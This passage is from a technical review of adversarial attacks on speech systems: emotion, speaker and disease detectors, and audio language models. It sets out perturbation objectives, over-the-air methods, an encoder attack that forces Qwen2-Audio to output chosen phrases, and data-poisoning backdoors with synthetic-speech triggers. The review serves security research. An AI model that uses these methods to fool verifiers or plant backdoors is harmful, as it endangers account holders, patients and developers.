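By that measure, the attacks differ greatly. The fast gradient sign attack on German speech shifted nearly every value by one standard deviation, which is large compared with the ordinary variation within a spectrogram. Much of that shift was unnecessary, since the attack cut accuracy to 17.1% at the smallest limit, with a fifth of the change.

DeepFool's figures are suspicious, because it is meant to find a nearly minimal perturbation. A second version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which like DeepFool minimises the Euclidean size of the perturbation, made changes of only 0.005 to 0.008 and still cut accuracy to between 9% and 19%. DeepFool's were more than 200 times as large. The cause may lie in how it calculates a step. If g is the gap between the scores of two labels, the estimated distance to the boundary between them is:

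|g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖

The recogniser's last layer converts its scores into probabilities. When the model is almost certain of a label, changing the input barely changes those probabilities, so their gradient is close to zero. DeepFool divides by the size of this gradient to calculate its step, so the step becomes huge. Applying DeepFool to the scores instead of the probabilities would probably have given a much smaller perturbation.

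The few-pixel results show how much an attack's effect depends on whether it changes the spectrogram or the waveform. Changing one spectrogram value out of 33,408 cut the English model's accuracy from 91.1% to 51.7%. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, changing one waveform sample almost never worked. A spectrogram value summarises the energy in a frequency band over 23 milliseconds. The few-pixel attack could change that value by any amount, while the waveform attack could change its sample by at most ε. An attacker who controls only the sound can't change a single spectrogram value in isolation, because neighbouring frames share half their samples.

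### Did anyone play the altered sound to the model?

Facchinetti and colleagues turned some attacked spectrograms back into audio and published examples. They write that listeners could usually detect an attack from a drop in volume. They report no formal listening test and, more importantly, no test of the recogniser on the rebuilt audio.

Rebuilding a waveform from the altered spectrogram could undo an attack, because a spectrogram computed from that waveform will differ from the one the attacker designed. A perturbation that relies on a hundred precisely chosen values could easily disappear. The experiments show that the classifier is fragile when someone can edit its input features, but not whether the same attacks would work on a system that accepts only recordings.

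The drop in volume is odd, because the published examples come from the saliency-map attack, which barely changes the average value. The researchers describe an almost uniform fall in amplitude with a few outlying points. The attack may raise a few values far above the rest, so that everything else becomes quieter when the software scales the result to its loudest point. Listeners usually notice the attack, so it is not inaudible, although a quiet recording might not make them suspicious.

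The waveform attacks by Gong and Poellabauer and by Chang and colleagues do not need such rebuilding, so their results are more relevant to real systems. An attacker could also mount a waveform attack on the network of Facchinetti and colleagues by passing gradients through the feature calculation.

### Small differences between languages and between the sexes

Accuracy averaged 6.3% for German, 6.7% for English and 6.8% for Italian across the five white-box attacks. Facchinetti and colleagues infer that the three languages are equally susceptible. In the preprint, they also rank English as the most vulnerable and Italian as the most resistant, partly by counting which corpus did worst under each attack. Differences of half a percentage point could be due to chance in test sets of 837 to 1,791 clips. The effect of language also can't be separated from other differences between the corpora,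 including the actors, the sentences, the amount of data and the five emotions each model learned.

White-box attacks reduced accuracy more for male than for female speech in 9 of 15 comparisons. A fair coin would give at least 9 heads out of 15 about 30% of the time, so this is no evidence of a real difference. Most gaps were between 0 and 4 percentage points, but the few-pixel attack produced larger ones. It left English accuracy at 22.5% for men and 41.9% for women, and German accuracy at 45.4% for men and 60.3% for women. In Italian the gap was smaller and reversed, with 38.9% for men and 33.9% for women. The Italian corpus has only six actors and the German one ten, so a few distinctive voices could produce such gaps.

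### Acted voices and a few hundred recordings

The clean accuracies of around 90% probably overstate how well these models work. After removing some emotions, Facchinetti and colleagues had 339 German, 420 Italian and 960 English recordings. They made eight extra versions of each by changing its speed or pitch, then cut everything into three-second clips. The test sets contain 20% of these clips, including altered versions. Unless the researchers kept all versions of a recording together, which they do not mention, a model would often have trained on a slightly faster or higher-pitched version of a test clip. The same actors also appear in training and testing. For comparison, the people who validated the Italian corpus recognised the intended emotion 80% of the time, though they chose from seven emotions and the model from five.

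Acted speech also makes the task easier. Actors tend to portray each emotion clearly and in a quiet room, while callers to a helpline may be mildly irritated, tired and speaking over traffic. Recognisers trained on natural speech usually assign labels with less confidence, which could make those labels easier to change. But they may also have learned from far more varied recordings than these small networks did, so it is hard to say whether a deployed recogniser would be more or less fragile. None of the three models could recognise anger, one of the emotions a call centre would most want to detect, because the researchers removed it from every corpus to balance the classes or to separate similar emotions.

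The exact percentages are thus a poor guide to practice, but the broader finding that networks without defences fail under white-box attack is better supported. It held for induced Italian speech, for the acted and improvised dialogues of IEMOCAP, and for all three acted corpora, whether the attacker altered waveforms or spectrograms.

### Larger encoders and quieter attacks

By 2026 the small networks trained from scratch on a few hundred recordings are mainly of historical interest. The 2024 results on fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 are closer to current systems, and PGD's success rates of 99% and 92% left little room for stronger white-box attacks at that volume. Newer work asks how well recognisers hold up against quieter perturbations and against several attacks at once. (*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* takes another route and tampers with the training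 data.)

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) tests the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on tasks that include four-emotion recognition on IEMOCAP. It sets the signal-to-noise ratio at 30 decibels, so the perturbation has a thousandth of the power of the speech. The attacks include a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and two attacks that take the defence into account. One of these two reduces the correct label's lead over the other labels, and the other moves the encoder's internal representation as far as possible from the original.

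The paper counts a clip as robust only if the model labels it correctly under every attack, which is much stricter than reporting accuracy for each attack separately. Suppose a model labels every clean clip correctly, but one attack makes it mislabel 40% of them and a second makes it mislabel a different 40%. Accuracy under each attack is 60%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 80% of the clips.

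A ratio for the whole clip doesn't guarantee that listeners will miss the perturbation, so the tests also include an attack shaped by a model of human hearing. Schönherr and colleagues used the same idea against speech transcription in 2018.

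## Can speaker recognition and health assessment from the voice be attacked?

Speaker recognition and health assessment from the voice can both be attacked, at least by someone who knows the model and can feed it an audio file. Researchers have studied attacks on speaker recognition far more thoroughly, and these have also worked when played through a loudspeaker in a real room. The evidence for health assessment comes mainly from two experiments published in 2024.

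### How a system decides that two voices match

A verification system doesn't compare two recordings sample by sample. A neural network F turns each recording into an embedding, typically a list of a few hundred numbers, and its developers train it so that recordings of the same person get similar lists. The system that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

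s = F(x₁) · F(x₂) / (‖F(x₁)‖ ‖F(x₂)‖)

The score s is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system accepts the speaker if s is at least a threshold θ. Zhang and colleagues set θ so that the system accepted strangers and rejected the right person at the same rate, 1.36%.

An impostor who speaks the recording x and wants to pass as the owner of the enrolled recording y looks for a perturbation δ that minimises:

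max(θ − s(F(x + δ), F(y)), −κ)

This loss falls as the score rises, and stops falling once the score exceeds the threshold θ by a safety margin κ. Suppose θ is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and the impostor's natural voice scores 0.2, or about 78.5 degrees. The perturbation has to turn the embedding by at least 18.5 degrees, but it doesn't have to align the two embeddings completely. Unlike a mimic, the impostor doesn't have to sound like the victim to a listener. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* traces the idea of attacking speaker verification with adversarial audio to Hautamäki and colleagues, who used professional impersonators.

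Someone who only wants to avoid recognition has an easier task, because the recording's embedding can move in any direction away from their enrolled one. Identification works in much the same way, except that the system compares the recording with every enrolled speaker.

### One noise for many voices

An impostor speaking live has no time to compute a new perturbation for each sentence. In 2020, two groups avoided this delay in attacks on speaker recognition by computing universal perturbations, which can be reused across sentences.

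Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, attacked an x-vector system. This widely used design averages its internal vectors over time before it computes the embedding. For each of 109 speakers an attacker might want to imitate, they trained a one-second noise on many speakers' recordings, skipping any recording on which the noise already worked. They repeated the noise to cover longer clips.

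In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a generator that turns 100 random numbers into 200 milliseconds of noise, so each new set of numbers gives a different attack. They attacked SincNet, which passes the raw waveform through learned frequency filters.

| Study and corpus | Speakers | Attack | Result | Reported noise level |
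|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, VCTK | 109 | Targeted | 99.95% success | Peak 19 dB below the speech |
| Xie and colleagues, VCTK | 109 | Targeted | 83.8% success | Peak 34 dB below the speech |
| Li and colleagues, TIMIT | 462 | Untargeted | Errors rose from 1.5% to 97.0% | Signal-to-noise ratio 49.9 dB |
| Li and colleagues, TIMIT | 462 | Targeted | 97.2% success | Signal-to-noise ratio 48.5 dB |
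| Li and colleagues, LibriSpeech | 2,484 | Untargeted | Errors rose from 0.3% to 96.3% | Signal-to-noise ratio 31.2 dB |
| Li and colleagues, LibriSpeech | 2,484 | Targeted | 64.1% success | Signal-to-noise ratio 29.9 dB |

The targeted results are stronger evidence than the untargeted ones, because random noise would almost never make SincNet choose one particular speaker out of 462. Li and colleagues point out that loud enough random noise can also produce many untargeted errors. Their generated noise usually caused more errors than random noise of the same power, but a 600-millisecond version did no better at ratios above 52 decibels.

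Some speakers were much easier to imitate than others. At its quietest setting, the attack by Xie and colleagues succeeded 95% of the time for the easiest target and 53% for the hardest. Li and colleagues tried five targets on LibriSpeech, and success rates ranged from 41% to 96%.

The loudness of these perturbations is less clear. Xie and colleagues report the ratio of the highest peaks, not of average power, and call the noise "quasi-imperceptible" without a listening test. Li and colleagues print a formula for the signal-to-noise ratio that leaves out the squares. If they used it, the standard ratio on TIMIT would be close to 100 decibels and the perturbation would be too faint for an ordinary 16-bit audio file to store, so the formula is probably a misprint. Their untargeted TIMIT clips scored 3.00 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of 4.5. Li and colleagues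 describe that score as noticeable but not intrusive noise. The LibriSpeech clips scored between 2.1 and 2.5.

Using a prepared noise is clearly faster, though. Xie and colleagues needed 0.015 seconds to apply one, compared with at least 15 seconds to compute a noise for a single recording. They call this a hundredfold speed-up, but their figures imply at least a thousandfold.

Both targets are now dated, and these experiments matter mainly because they showed that universal attacks on speaker recognition were possible. A newer attack, described in *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification* (2026), confines the distortion to the high-energy parts of the speech to preserve its perceived quality.

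### What a room does to a perturbation

The experiments in the table fed sound files directly to the model. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) calls this an over-the-line attack. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone records it.

Playback is harder for the attacker because sound reaches the microphone along many paths. Part of it travels straight there, and the rest arrives later after bouncing off walls and furniture. Engineers describe all these delayed copies with a room impulse response r, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. The recorded signal is the convolution of the played signal with r:

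recorded sample at time t = Σ rₖ · xₜ₋ₖ

Echoes in the room mix each recorded sample with many earlier ones. A gradient attack depends on changing each sample in a particular direction, and the mixing makes many of those changes cancel. At 4,000 hertz, half a wavelength is about 4 centimetres, so moving the loudspeaker that much closer to the microphone reverses the sign of the perturbation at that frequency, relative to a voice that comes from elsewhere. The loudspeaker and microphone also change the balance of frequencies, and the room adds noise.

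Timing the noise is also difficult, because the attacker can't know to the millisecond when a person will start to speak. Repeating a short noise helps, since some part of it is always playing. Exact timing also matters less because the recogniser averages its evidence over the whole clip.

Xie and colleagues tested how echoes affect an attack by simulating a room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres. A perturbation that succeeded almost every time when given to the system as a file succeeded 1.3% of the time in the simulated room, close to the 0.9% expected from picking one of 109 speakers at random. They then trained new perturbations with a randomly chosen simulated echo at each step, so that only patterns that survive many different echoes remained. The new perturbations succeeded 90.2% of the time at the same loudness and 78.3% at the quietest setting.

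The test conditions were easier for the attack than real ones would be. The training and test echoes both came from simulated rooms with the same dimensions and differed only in where the loudspeaker and microphone stood. The simulation also passed the voice and the perturbation through the same echo, as if one loudspeaker had played both, but a live speaker and a hidden loudspeaker would be in different places.

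### An impostor who talks over a laptop

Zhang and colleagues tested that arrangement in a real meeting room. They modelled their target on payment and banking apps that ask the user to read out a new text, such as random digits. The apps then check for signs that a loudspeaker played the voice, compare the words with the requested text, and compare the speaker with the enrolled customer. A prepared recording usually fails one of the first two checks, so they had the impostor read the text aloud while a nearby laptop played the perturbation.

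The attack computed the perturbation in two stages. The first stage raised the speaker score on 15 recordings of the impostor saying different things. The second kept the score above the threshold while shrinking the perturbation's spectrum, so that a speech recogniser could still recognise the words. The impostor needed full knowledge of the speaker model but no knowledge of the other two checks.

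In the meeting room, two men took turns impersonating each other, with the microphone 1.7 metres away. All their attempts passed the speaker check. Without the second stage, 80% passed. Random noise with the same max-norm never worked. The perturbation raised the speech recogniser's word error rate from 11.4% to 15.0%, a smaller increase than the random noise caused.

Random noise never worked, which is good evidence that the perturbation's direction mattered and not only its loudness. The 100% success rate is less certain, because each man read only 15 sentences, and 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 90%. The published success rates also exclude the attempts in which a woman impersonated the men. About a third of attempts would have failed the replay check, which the recordings passed 67.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% for adversarial recordings made with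 earlier methods.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes another attack that playback weakened. It succeeded 98% of the time when the audio was supplied as a file and 50% of the time when it was played over the air. The survey also covers a universal perturbation against systems that expect a fixed passphrase. It let an attacker through with the wrong phrase, without needing the victim's enrolment recording.

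### Does the choice of words matter?

An attack meant to change a transcript can also impair speaker recognition. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, used Carlini and Wagner's method to make DeepSpeech transcribe recordings of 109 speakers as one of 16 chosen sentences. They then checked whether two speaker recognisers, ECAPA-TDNN and a ResNet, still matched each altered recording to its speaker. The attack's objective did not include speaker identity, so any loss of identity was a side effect.

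The table gives the share of altered recordings that each recogniser still matched to the right person, at a threshold that accepts one in a thousand impostor comparisons.

| Sentence that DeepSpeech had to output | Words | ECAPA-TDNN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| "do go big bag dig" | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| "shhh she sees the sea fish" | 6 | 99.1% | 100% |
| "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf" | 7 | 84.2% | 95.8% |
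| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 9 | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| A sentence dense with consonants | 17 | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| A long sentence containing every letter | 19 | 44.4% | 71.6% |

Dar and colleagues conclude that phonetic content matters, and that fricatives (hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh") and affricates (such as "ch") are especially unstable. Their results fit this poorly. The sentence made up almost entirely of "s" and "sh" sounds barely affected recognition, while "glib jocks quiz nymph", only one word longer, impaired it much more.

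The loudness of the perturbations is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Longer and stranger sentences need larger perturbations, and the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from about 40 decibels down to about 15. Dar and colleagues note this link, but they report no test with random noise of equal power, which would show how much of the loss comes from the sounds in the target sentence. The number of speakers also falls from 109 for the short sentences to 47 for the 17-word one, and they don't say why.

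The experiment shows that a perturbation designed to change the words a speech recognizer transcribes can also make a speaker verifier reject the real speaker. It gives no evidence that the same perturbation would make the verifier accept a chosen impostor.

### Sex and age

Gong and Poellabauer's 2017 experiment, which used a small network and ten speakers, remains the main direct evidence on attacks that try to change a system's estimate of a speaker's sex. The later studies of speaker recognition do not try to change estimates of sex or age.

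When supplied as files, Zhang and colleagues' perturbations fooled the verifier about equally often whether the impostor and target were of the same sex (98.7%) or different sexes (96.4%). But attacks across the sexes took 1,872 steps on average, against 846 for the same sex, and the result was slightly louder. This is what one would expect if embeddings of men and women lie further apart than those of people of the same sex. It also suggests, but does not prove, that a perturbation that makes a woman's voice match a man's would mislead a sex classifier that uses the same embedding. The embedding might still not cross the classifier's boundary, because the attack only has to bring it within the threshold angle of the target.

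The vulnerability of age estimation is even less certain. An age estimator that relies on a speaker embedding would presumably share some of the embedding's weaknesses, but we don't know how many years a faint perturbation could add to or subtract from the estimate.

### A perturbation with a millionth of the power

*Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Automatic Pathological Speech Detection Approaches* (Amiri and Kodrasi, Interspeech, September 2024) reports gradient attacks on two detectors of Parkinson's disease. Such systems detect the slurred, quiet or monotonous speech that the disease often causes. The recordings came from PC-GITA, a Spanish-language corpus of 50 patients and 50 healthy speakers, with just under a minute of speech from each.

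One detector was a small convolutional network that classified half-second segments of speech using their spectrograms. The other averaged the vectors from a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder over each utterance and passed the average through two more layers. Each detector then combined its results for all of a speaker's recordings into one decision. On unaltered speech, the convolutional network classified 76.6% of speakers correctly and the wav2vec 2.0 system 82.6%.

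Amiri and Kodrasi attacked the waveform with ten steps of projected gradient descent and full knowledge of each model. They tried limits on the signal-to-noise ratio from 0 to 100 decibels. At 60 decibels, the accuracy of both detectors was already below the 50% that guessing would achieve, though wav2vec 2.0 was somewhat more robust than the convolutional network.

At 60 decibels, the perturbation has a millionth of the power of the speech, or about a thousandth of its amplitude. Because a single ratio is weak evidence of what people hear, Amiri and Kodrasi also compared each altered recording with its original on four measures:

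- Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) predicts how well people would understand the speech. Identical recordings score 1.
- PESQ predicts how people would rate the quality. Identical recordings score 4.6 in the version that Amiri and Kodrasi used.
- Cepstral distance measures how far the smooth outlines of the two spectra differ. Identical recordings score 0 decibels.
- The frequency-weighted segmental signal-to-noise ratio is calculated in short stretches and gives more weight to some frequencies than others. Identical recordings score 35 decibels.

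Amiri and Kodrasi conclude from all four measures that the perturbation was imperceptible at 60 decibels and above. They ran no listening test, but the claim is more plausible here than for most attacks on emotion or identity recognition. If someone plays the speech at conversational level, around 60 decibels of sound pressure, the perturbation is at about 0 decibels, roughly the faintest sound a healthy young ear can detect.

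The accuracy below 50% also indicates that the perturbation's direction mattered, since noise that only hid the signs of illness would have reduced accuracy only to chance.

A second experiment supports this even more clearly. Amiri and Kodrasi trained the convolutional network on speech mixed with real background noise, from places such as a café, a kitchen and a city street, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels. The network classified 65% to 71% of speakers correctly when tested on speech with the same kind of noise. Adding a perturbation 60 decibels below the noisy speech reduced accuracy to between 0.2% and 3.4%, although the background noise had about 30,000 times the power of the perturbation. Half the speakers were patients and half were healthy, so accuracy this low means that the attack reversed nearly every correct decision in both groups.

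Amiri and Kodrasi also tried adversarial training, a defence in which developers attack a model while they train it and teach it the right labels for the attacked recordings. They used perturbations at 60 decibels, then made new attacks on the trained network. It was more accurate under attack than the original network, but its accuracy was still very low, and it was less accurate on clean speech. They suggest that the cause may be mislabelled recordings, too little network capacity or too little data. They tested only one small network and one training limit, because adversarial training of the wav2vec 2.0 system would have needed more computing power than they had. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the defence could work with a larger model and more patients.

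The perturbations were strongest at high frequencies, where speech has less energy. Amiri and Kodrasi infer that the detectors tend to learn irrelevant features there. They may be right, but high frequencies also carry the hiss of consonants such as "s", and imprecise consonants can be a symptom of neurological disease. The region could therefore be useful for detection even if the detectors are too sensitive to changes in it.

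All of these attacks altered stored files. An attacker would need access to the recording between the microphone and the detector. The experiment also doesn't show that such a faint signal would survive phone compression or playback in a room.

### Tones, lower voices and gradients

*Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning-Based Voice Disorder Detection Systems* (Perelli, Panzino and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient attacks with crude changes that anyone with an audio editor could make. The six detectors it tested covered disorders of the vocal folds, such as cysts, polyps and paralysis. The recordings came from a Spanish corpus of 200 short clips and from 520 recordings of the vowel "a" in a German one. The attacks only tried to get healthy voices labelled as disordered.

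They used three kinds of change:

- **An added tone.** A steady sine wave at a frequency from 50 to 150 hertz cut the share of healthy voices labelled healthy from between 70% and 90% to below 40% at the louder settings. Loudness mattered much more than frequency.
- **A change of pitch.** Lowering the voice reduced the share as well, but by less than the tones did.
- **Gradient attacks.** The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent fooled the detectors with ε as small as 0.001. Those built on MobileNet, an image network that Perelli and colleagues adapted to spectrograms, were the most fragile.

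At ε = 0.1, projected gradient descent pushed the scores towards "disordered", as intended, but the fast gradient sign method pushed them towards "healthy". Its single large step may have overshot, as it may also have done in Facchinetti and colleagues' test on emotion in English speech.

The comparison suggests that gradient-based attacks achieve more with smaller changes, but it does not measure the changes on a common scale. Perelli and colleagues report neither a listening test nor a signal-to-noise ratio. They say they chose the main pitch change, five semitones, to keep the voice close to the original. But it lowers a voice at 200 hertz to about 150, which most people would notice. It may also change a clinician's conclusion, because clinicians recognise voice disorders partly by pitch. The tones ranged in amplitude from 0.2 to 0.9, and Perelli and colleagues describe the loudest as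 a significant disturbance.

The pitch and tone changes are better evidence of poor reliability than of adversarial weakness. European mains electricity hums at 50 hertz, one of the frequencies tested, so a badly shielded microphone could add such a tone to a healthy patient's recording without any attacker.

### What a wrong label means for a patient

A false negative means an ill person is told that nothing is wrong. Voice disorders range from strain to cancer, so someone whose hoarseness comes from a tumour might put off the examination that would find it. Speech problems can be an early sign of Parkinson's disease, so missing them could delay a diagnosis.

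A false positive sends a healthy person for tests they don't need. For a suspected voice disorder, these usually include an interview, listening tests and laryngoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the vocal folds with a camera or mirror. The false positive causes worry and expense, and it can also harm the person outside the clinic. Perelli and colleagues give the examples of an employer who rejects a job applicant and an insurer who charges a customer more for health insurance because of a falsified recording.

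False positives are common in screening even without an attack. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have Parkinson's disease, with a detector that is 82.6% accurate for both patients and healthy people. It would find about 8 of the 10 patients and wrongly flag about 172 of the others, so fewer than one in twenty flagged people would have the disease. Doctors would therefore check positive results by other means, which limits the harm a forged positive could do. A forged negative is more dangerous because nobody normally follows up a patient who tests negative.

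Perelli and colleagues did not test whether an attack can hide an illness. The near-total reversal that Amiri and Kodrasi achieved on noisy speech is the best available evidence that it can.

### Detectors that listen to the room

One reason to expect such fragility is that recordings of patients are hard to collect, and many corpora are tiny. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Sheikh, Sahidullah and Kodrasi, 2025) lists TORGO, one of the best known, with 8 patients and 7 healthy speakers. In a small corpus, almost any accidental difference between patients and healthy speakers can help a network separate them. Clinicians may also disagree about a diagnosis made by ear, so some labels are probably wrong.

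Background noise is one such difference. If researchers record patients in a hospital and healthy volunteers in a laboratory, a detector can score well by learning to tell the rooms apart. Earlier work had found that the noise in TORGO and in UA-Speech, another widely used corpus, differs between the groups. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, measured the effect of such differences. They added one noise to the clean PC-GITA recordings of all the healthy speakers and a different one to those of all the patients, for example kitchen noise for one group and living room noise for the other. They trained the two kinds of detector on these recordings and tested them with and without the noise.

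| Noise in the training data | Detector | Accuracy with the noise | Accuracy on clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different noises, both 20 dB below the speech | Convolutional network | 99.9% | 54.1% |
| Different noises, both 20 dB below the speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 98.1% | 70.3% |
| Different noises, both 40 dB below the speech | Convolutional network | 84.8% | 77.2% |
| Different noises, both 40 dB below the speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 82.9% | 81.5% |
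| Healthy speakers at 20 dB, patients at 40 dB | Convolutional network | 99.5% | 51.3% |
| Healthy speakers at 20 dB, patients at 40 dB | wav2vec 2.0 | 95.5% | 53.6% |

The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 54.1% when the noise was removed, which means it had learned almost nothing about Parkinson's disease. The better recogniser of the two, wav2vec 2.0, failed in the same way when the noise also differed in loudness.

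Amiri and Kodrasi took background noise from the pauses in one group's recordings and mixed it into the other group's, so that the noise no longer distinguished the two groups. In the 20-decibel case, this raised the convolutional network's accuracy on clean speech from 54.1% to 67.4%. Using the exact noise instead of an estimate from the pauses raised it to 68.3%.

A detector that relies on faint background sound is easy to attack, because adding the right room noise could change the diagnosis without changing the voice. But this can't fully explain the successful attacks on Parkinson's detectors, since those detectors were trained on PC-GITA recordings without added noise, which Amiri and Kodrasi treat as clean in both studies.

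Noise is only one of several possible shortcuts. In *Towards a Corpus (and Language)-Independent Screening of Parkinson’s Disease*, Ibarra, Arias-Londoño and colleagues (2023) note that such models often do worse when they have to handle several corpora, and that their internal representations tend to group recordings by corpus. For depression, the shortcut may be the speaker's identity. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed* (2026) varied the number of speakers shared between the training and test data while keeping the amount of training data constant. Three different architectures relied on who was speaking, and detectors that classified depression well could still recognise individual speakers well. If a depression detector partly recognises people, a perturbation that disguises the speaker might also change the diagnosis, though nobody seems to have tested this.

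### Few attacks on health detectors since 2024

No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to target the output of a detector of depression, dementia, Parkinson's disease or cough. The closest recent work on dementia, *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (Kenne, Anaadumba and Alam, 2026), uses a perturbation to protect the speaker's privacy while keeping dementia detectable. It concentrates the perturbation on keywords so that an eavesdropper's speech recogniser fails, with a word error rate of 1.00, but the rhythm and intonation that indicate dementia remain.

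*Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) applied an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method to classifiers of respiratory sounds. The aim was to find typical and atypical examples that would help people understand a classifier's decisions, not to measure the threat. The method transfers easily to these classifiers, so the lack of later attacks suggests little research more than it suggests robust classifiers.

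## Are systems built on large pre-trained speech models also vulnerable?

They are, and the way developers build them creates two weaknesses that a small network trained from scratch doesn't have. Many systems may share one encoder, so a perturbation made for that encoder can disrupt several tasks at once. Developers also rely on other people's data and components, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with a model before anyone uses it.

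### One encoder, many tasks

Training a large encoder takes far more computation than reusing one. Developers often freeze the encoder, take a weighted average of the vectors from its layers, and train a small network, called a head, to turn the result into an answer. An emotion recogniser and a speaker identifier built this way may differ only in their layer weights and heads. Other developers also fine-tune the encoder, as with the emotion recognisers that projected gradient descent fooled more than 90% of the time in 2024.

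Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, asked how much damage an attacker could do with knowledge of the encoder alone. They looked for the perturbation that moves the encoder's output furthest:

maximise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here z is the plain average of the encoder's layers, because the attacker doesn't know how any particular system weights them. The formula doesn't use a label or depend on the task. Wu and colleagues solved it with the basic iterative method and tested the altered recordings on nine tasks, using 100 recordings at a time. The table gives results for systems built on wav2vec 2.0, which made no errors on the unaltered recordings in these tasks.

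| Task and measure | Attack made on wav2vec 2.0 | Attack made on HuBERT | Random noise of similar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, accuracy | 79.3% | 87.3% | 95.7% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 81.3% | 87.7% | 97.7% |
| Speaker verification, accuracy | 91.7% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Intent of a spoken command, accuracy | 55.7% | 88.3% | 93.7% |
| Transcription, word error rate | 19.2% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

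One perturbation per recording therefore worsened performance on every task, far more than random noise did. But it changed only about a fifth of the emotion labels. An attacker who doesn't know the head can change the encoder's output a lot without moving it across the boundary between two labels.

The attack also lost much of its strength when Wu and colleagues computed it on a different encoder. However, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) showed in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that targeted attacks do transfer between speech recognisers built on self-supervised encoders, and they identified self-supervised pre-training as the main cause. Their evidence is about transcription, so it doesn't show how well an attack on emotion or identity recognition would transfer.

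### Asking a language model about a voice

A speech language model replaces the head with a large language model. An encoder turns the recording into vectors, a connecting module converts these into a form the language model can process, and the user states the task in words, such as "Detect the gender of the speaker." The same system can transcribe speech, translate it or describe the speaker's mood. All its information about the sound still passes through the encoder.

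Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, took advantage of this bottleneck. Their target was Qwen2-Audio, an open model that uses the encoder of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. They synthesised a recording of a chosen phrase, passed it through the encoder and kept the resulting vectors. They then searched for one fixed perturbation that would make the encoder's output for any recording point in the same direction as those vectors, frame by frame:

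loss = average over frames t of [1 − cos(hₜ(x + δ), hₜ(target))]

The search for perturbations did not use the language model. The perturbations changed each sample by at most 0.02. On three datasets not used in the search, they made Qwen2-Audio output exactly the chosen phrase ("Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" or "I will delete your data") between 72.8% and 92.6% of the time, depending on the phrase.

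Ziv and colleagues argue that the risk spreads because companies combine open encoders with closed language models. The argument is plausible, but their experiments cover only one model. A company that fine-tunes its copy of an encoder changes the vectors that the attack depends on, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that even a moderate mismatch could weaken the attack. Ziv and colleagues also did not try to change a judgement about the speaker. Their method could in principle use a recording of an angry voice as its target, but the model might then also output the words in that recording.

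### How a backdoor works

The attacks described so far alter a recording given to a trained model. A backdoor attack starts earlier, by altering the training data. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a short sound, and a target label, such as "angry". They add the trigger to some training recordings and relabel them with the target label. When a developer trains a model on the poisoned data, the model learns both to recognise emotion and to associate the trigger with the target label. The attacker can later add the trigger to any recording to get that label.

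A successful backdoor has to meet two conditions. Write T(x) for the recording x with the trigger added:

1. accuracy of the poisoned model on clean audio ≈ accuracy of a clean model on clean audio
2. probability that f(T(x)) = target label ≈ 1

The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden from a developer who runs ordinary tests on the model. Without it, the second would be trivial to meet, since a model that labels every recording angry also does so when the trigger is present.

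Unlike a gradient attack, a backdoor attack requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker must be able to tamper with the training data. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) consider this realistic because developers often crowdsource large datasets or collect them from the web, and some pay outside companies to train their models.

### A synthetic voice that means "angry"

*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, by Huang, Xie and Zhang (June 2026), reports the most detailed test on emotion recognisers. Their trigger was a snippet of neutral synthetic speech, a tenth as long as the average utterance. They mixed it into each recording four-fifths of the way through, and the target label was always "angry". They fine-tuned four encoders on four corpora and poisoned between 10% and 100% of the training recordings.

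Clean accuracy held up fairly well. It averaged 84.6% over all the combinations and poisoning shares up to 60%, compared with 87.0% without poisoning. There was almost no loss on the Arabic corpus and an average loss of 4.6 percentage points on the English one. In the worst case, data2vec on English, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.6%, enough for a careful developer to notice.

The next table gives attack success rates with 60% of the training data poisoned.

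| Corpus | Emotions | data2vec | UniSpeech-SAT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD (Arabic) | 3 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 88.0% |
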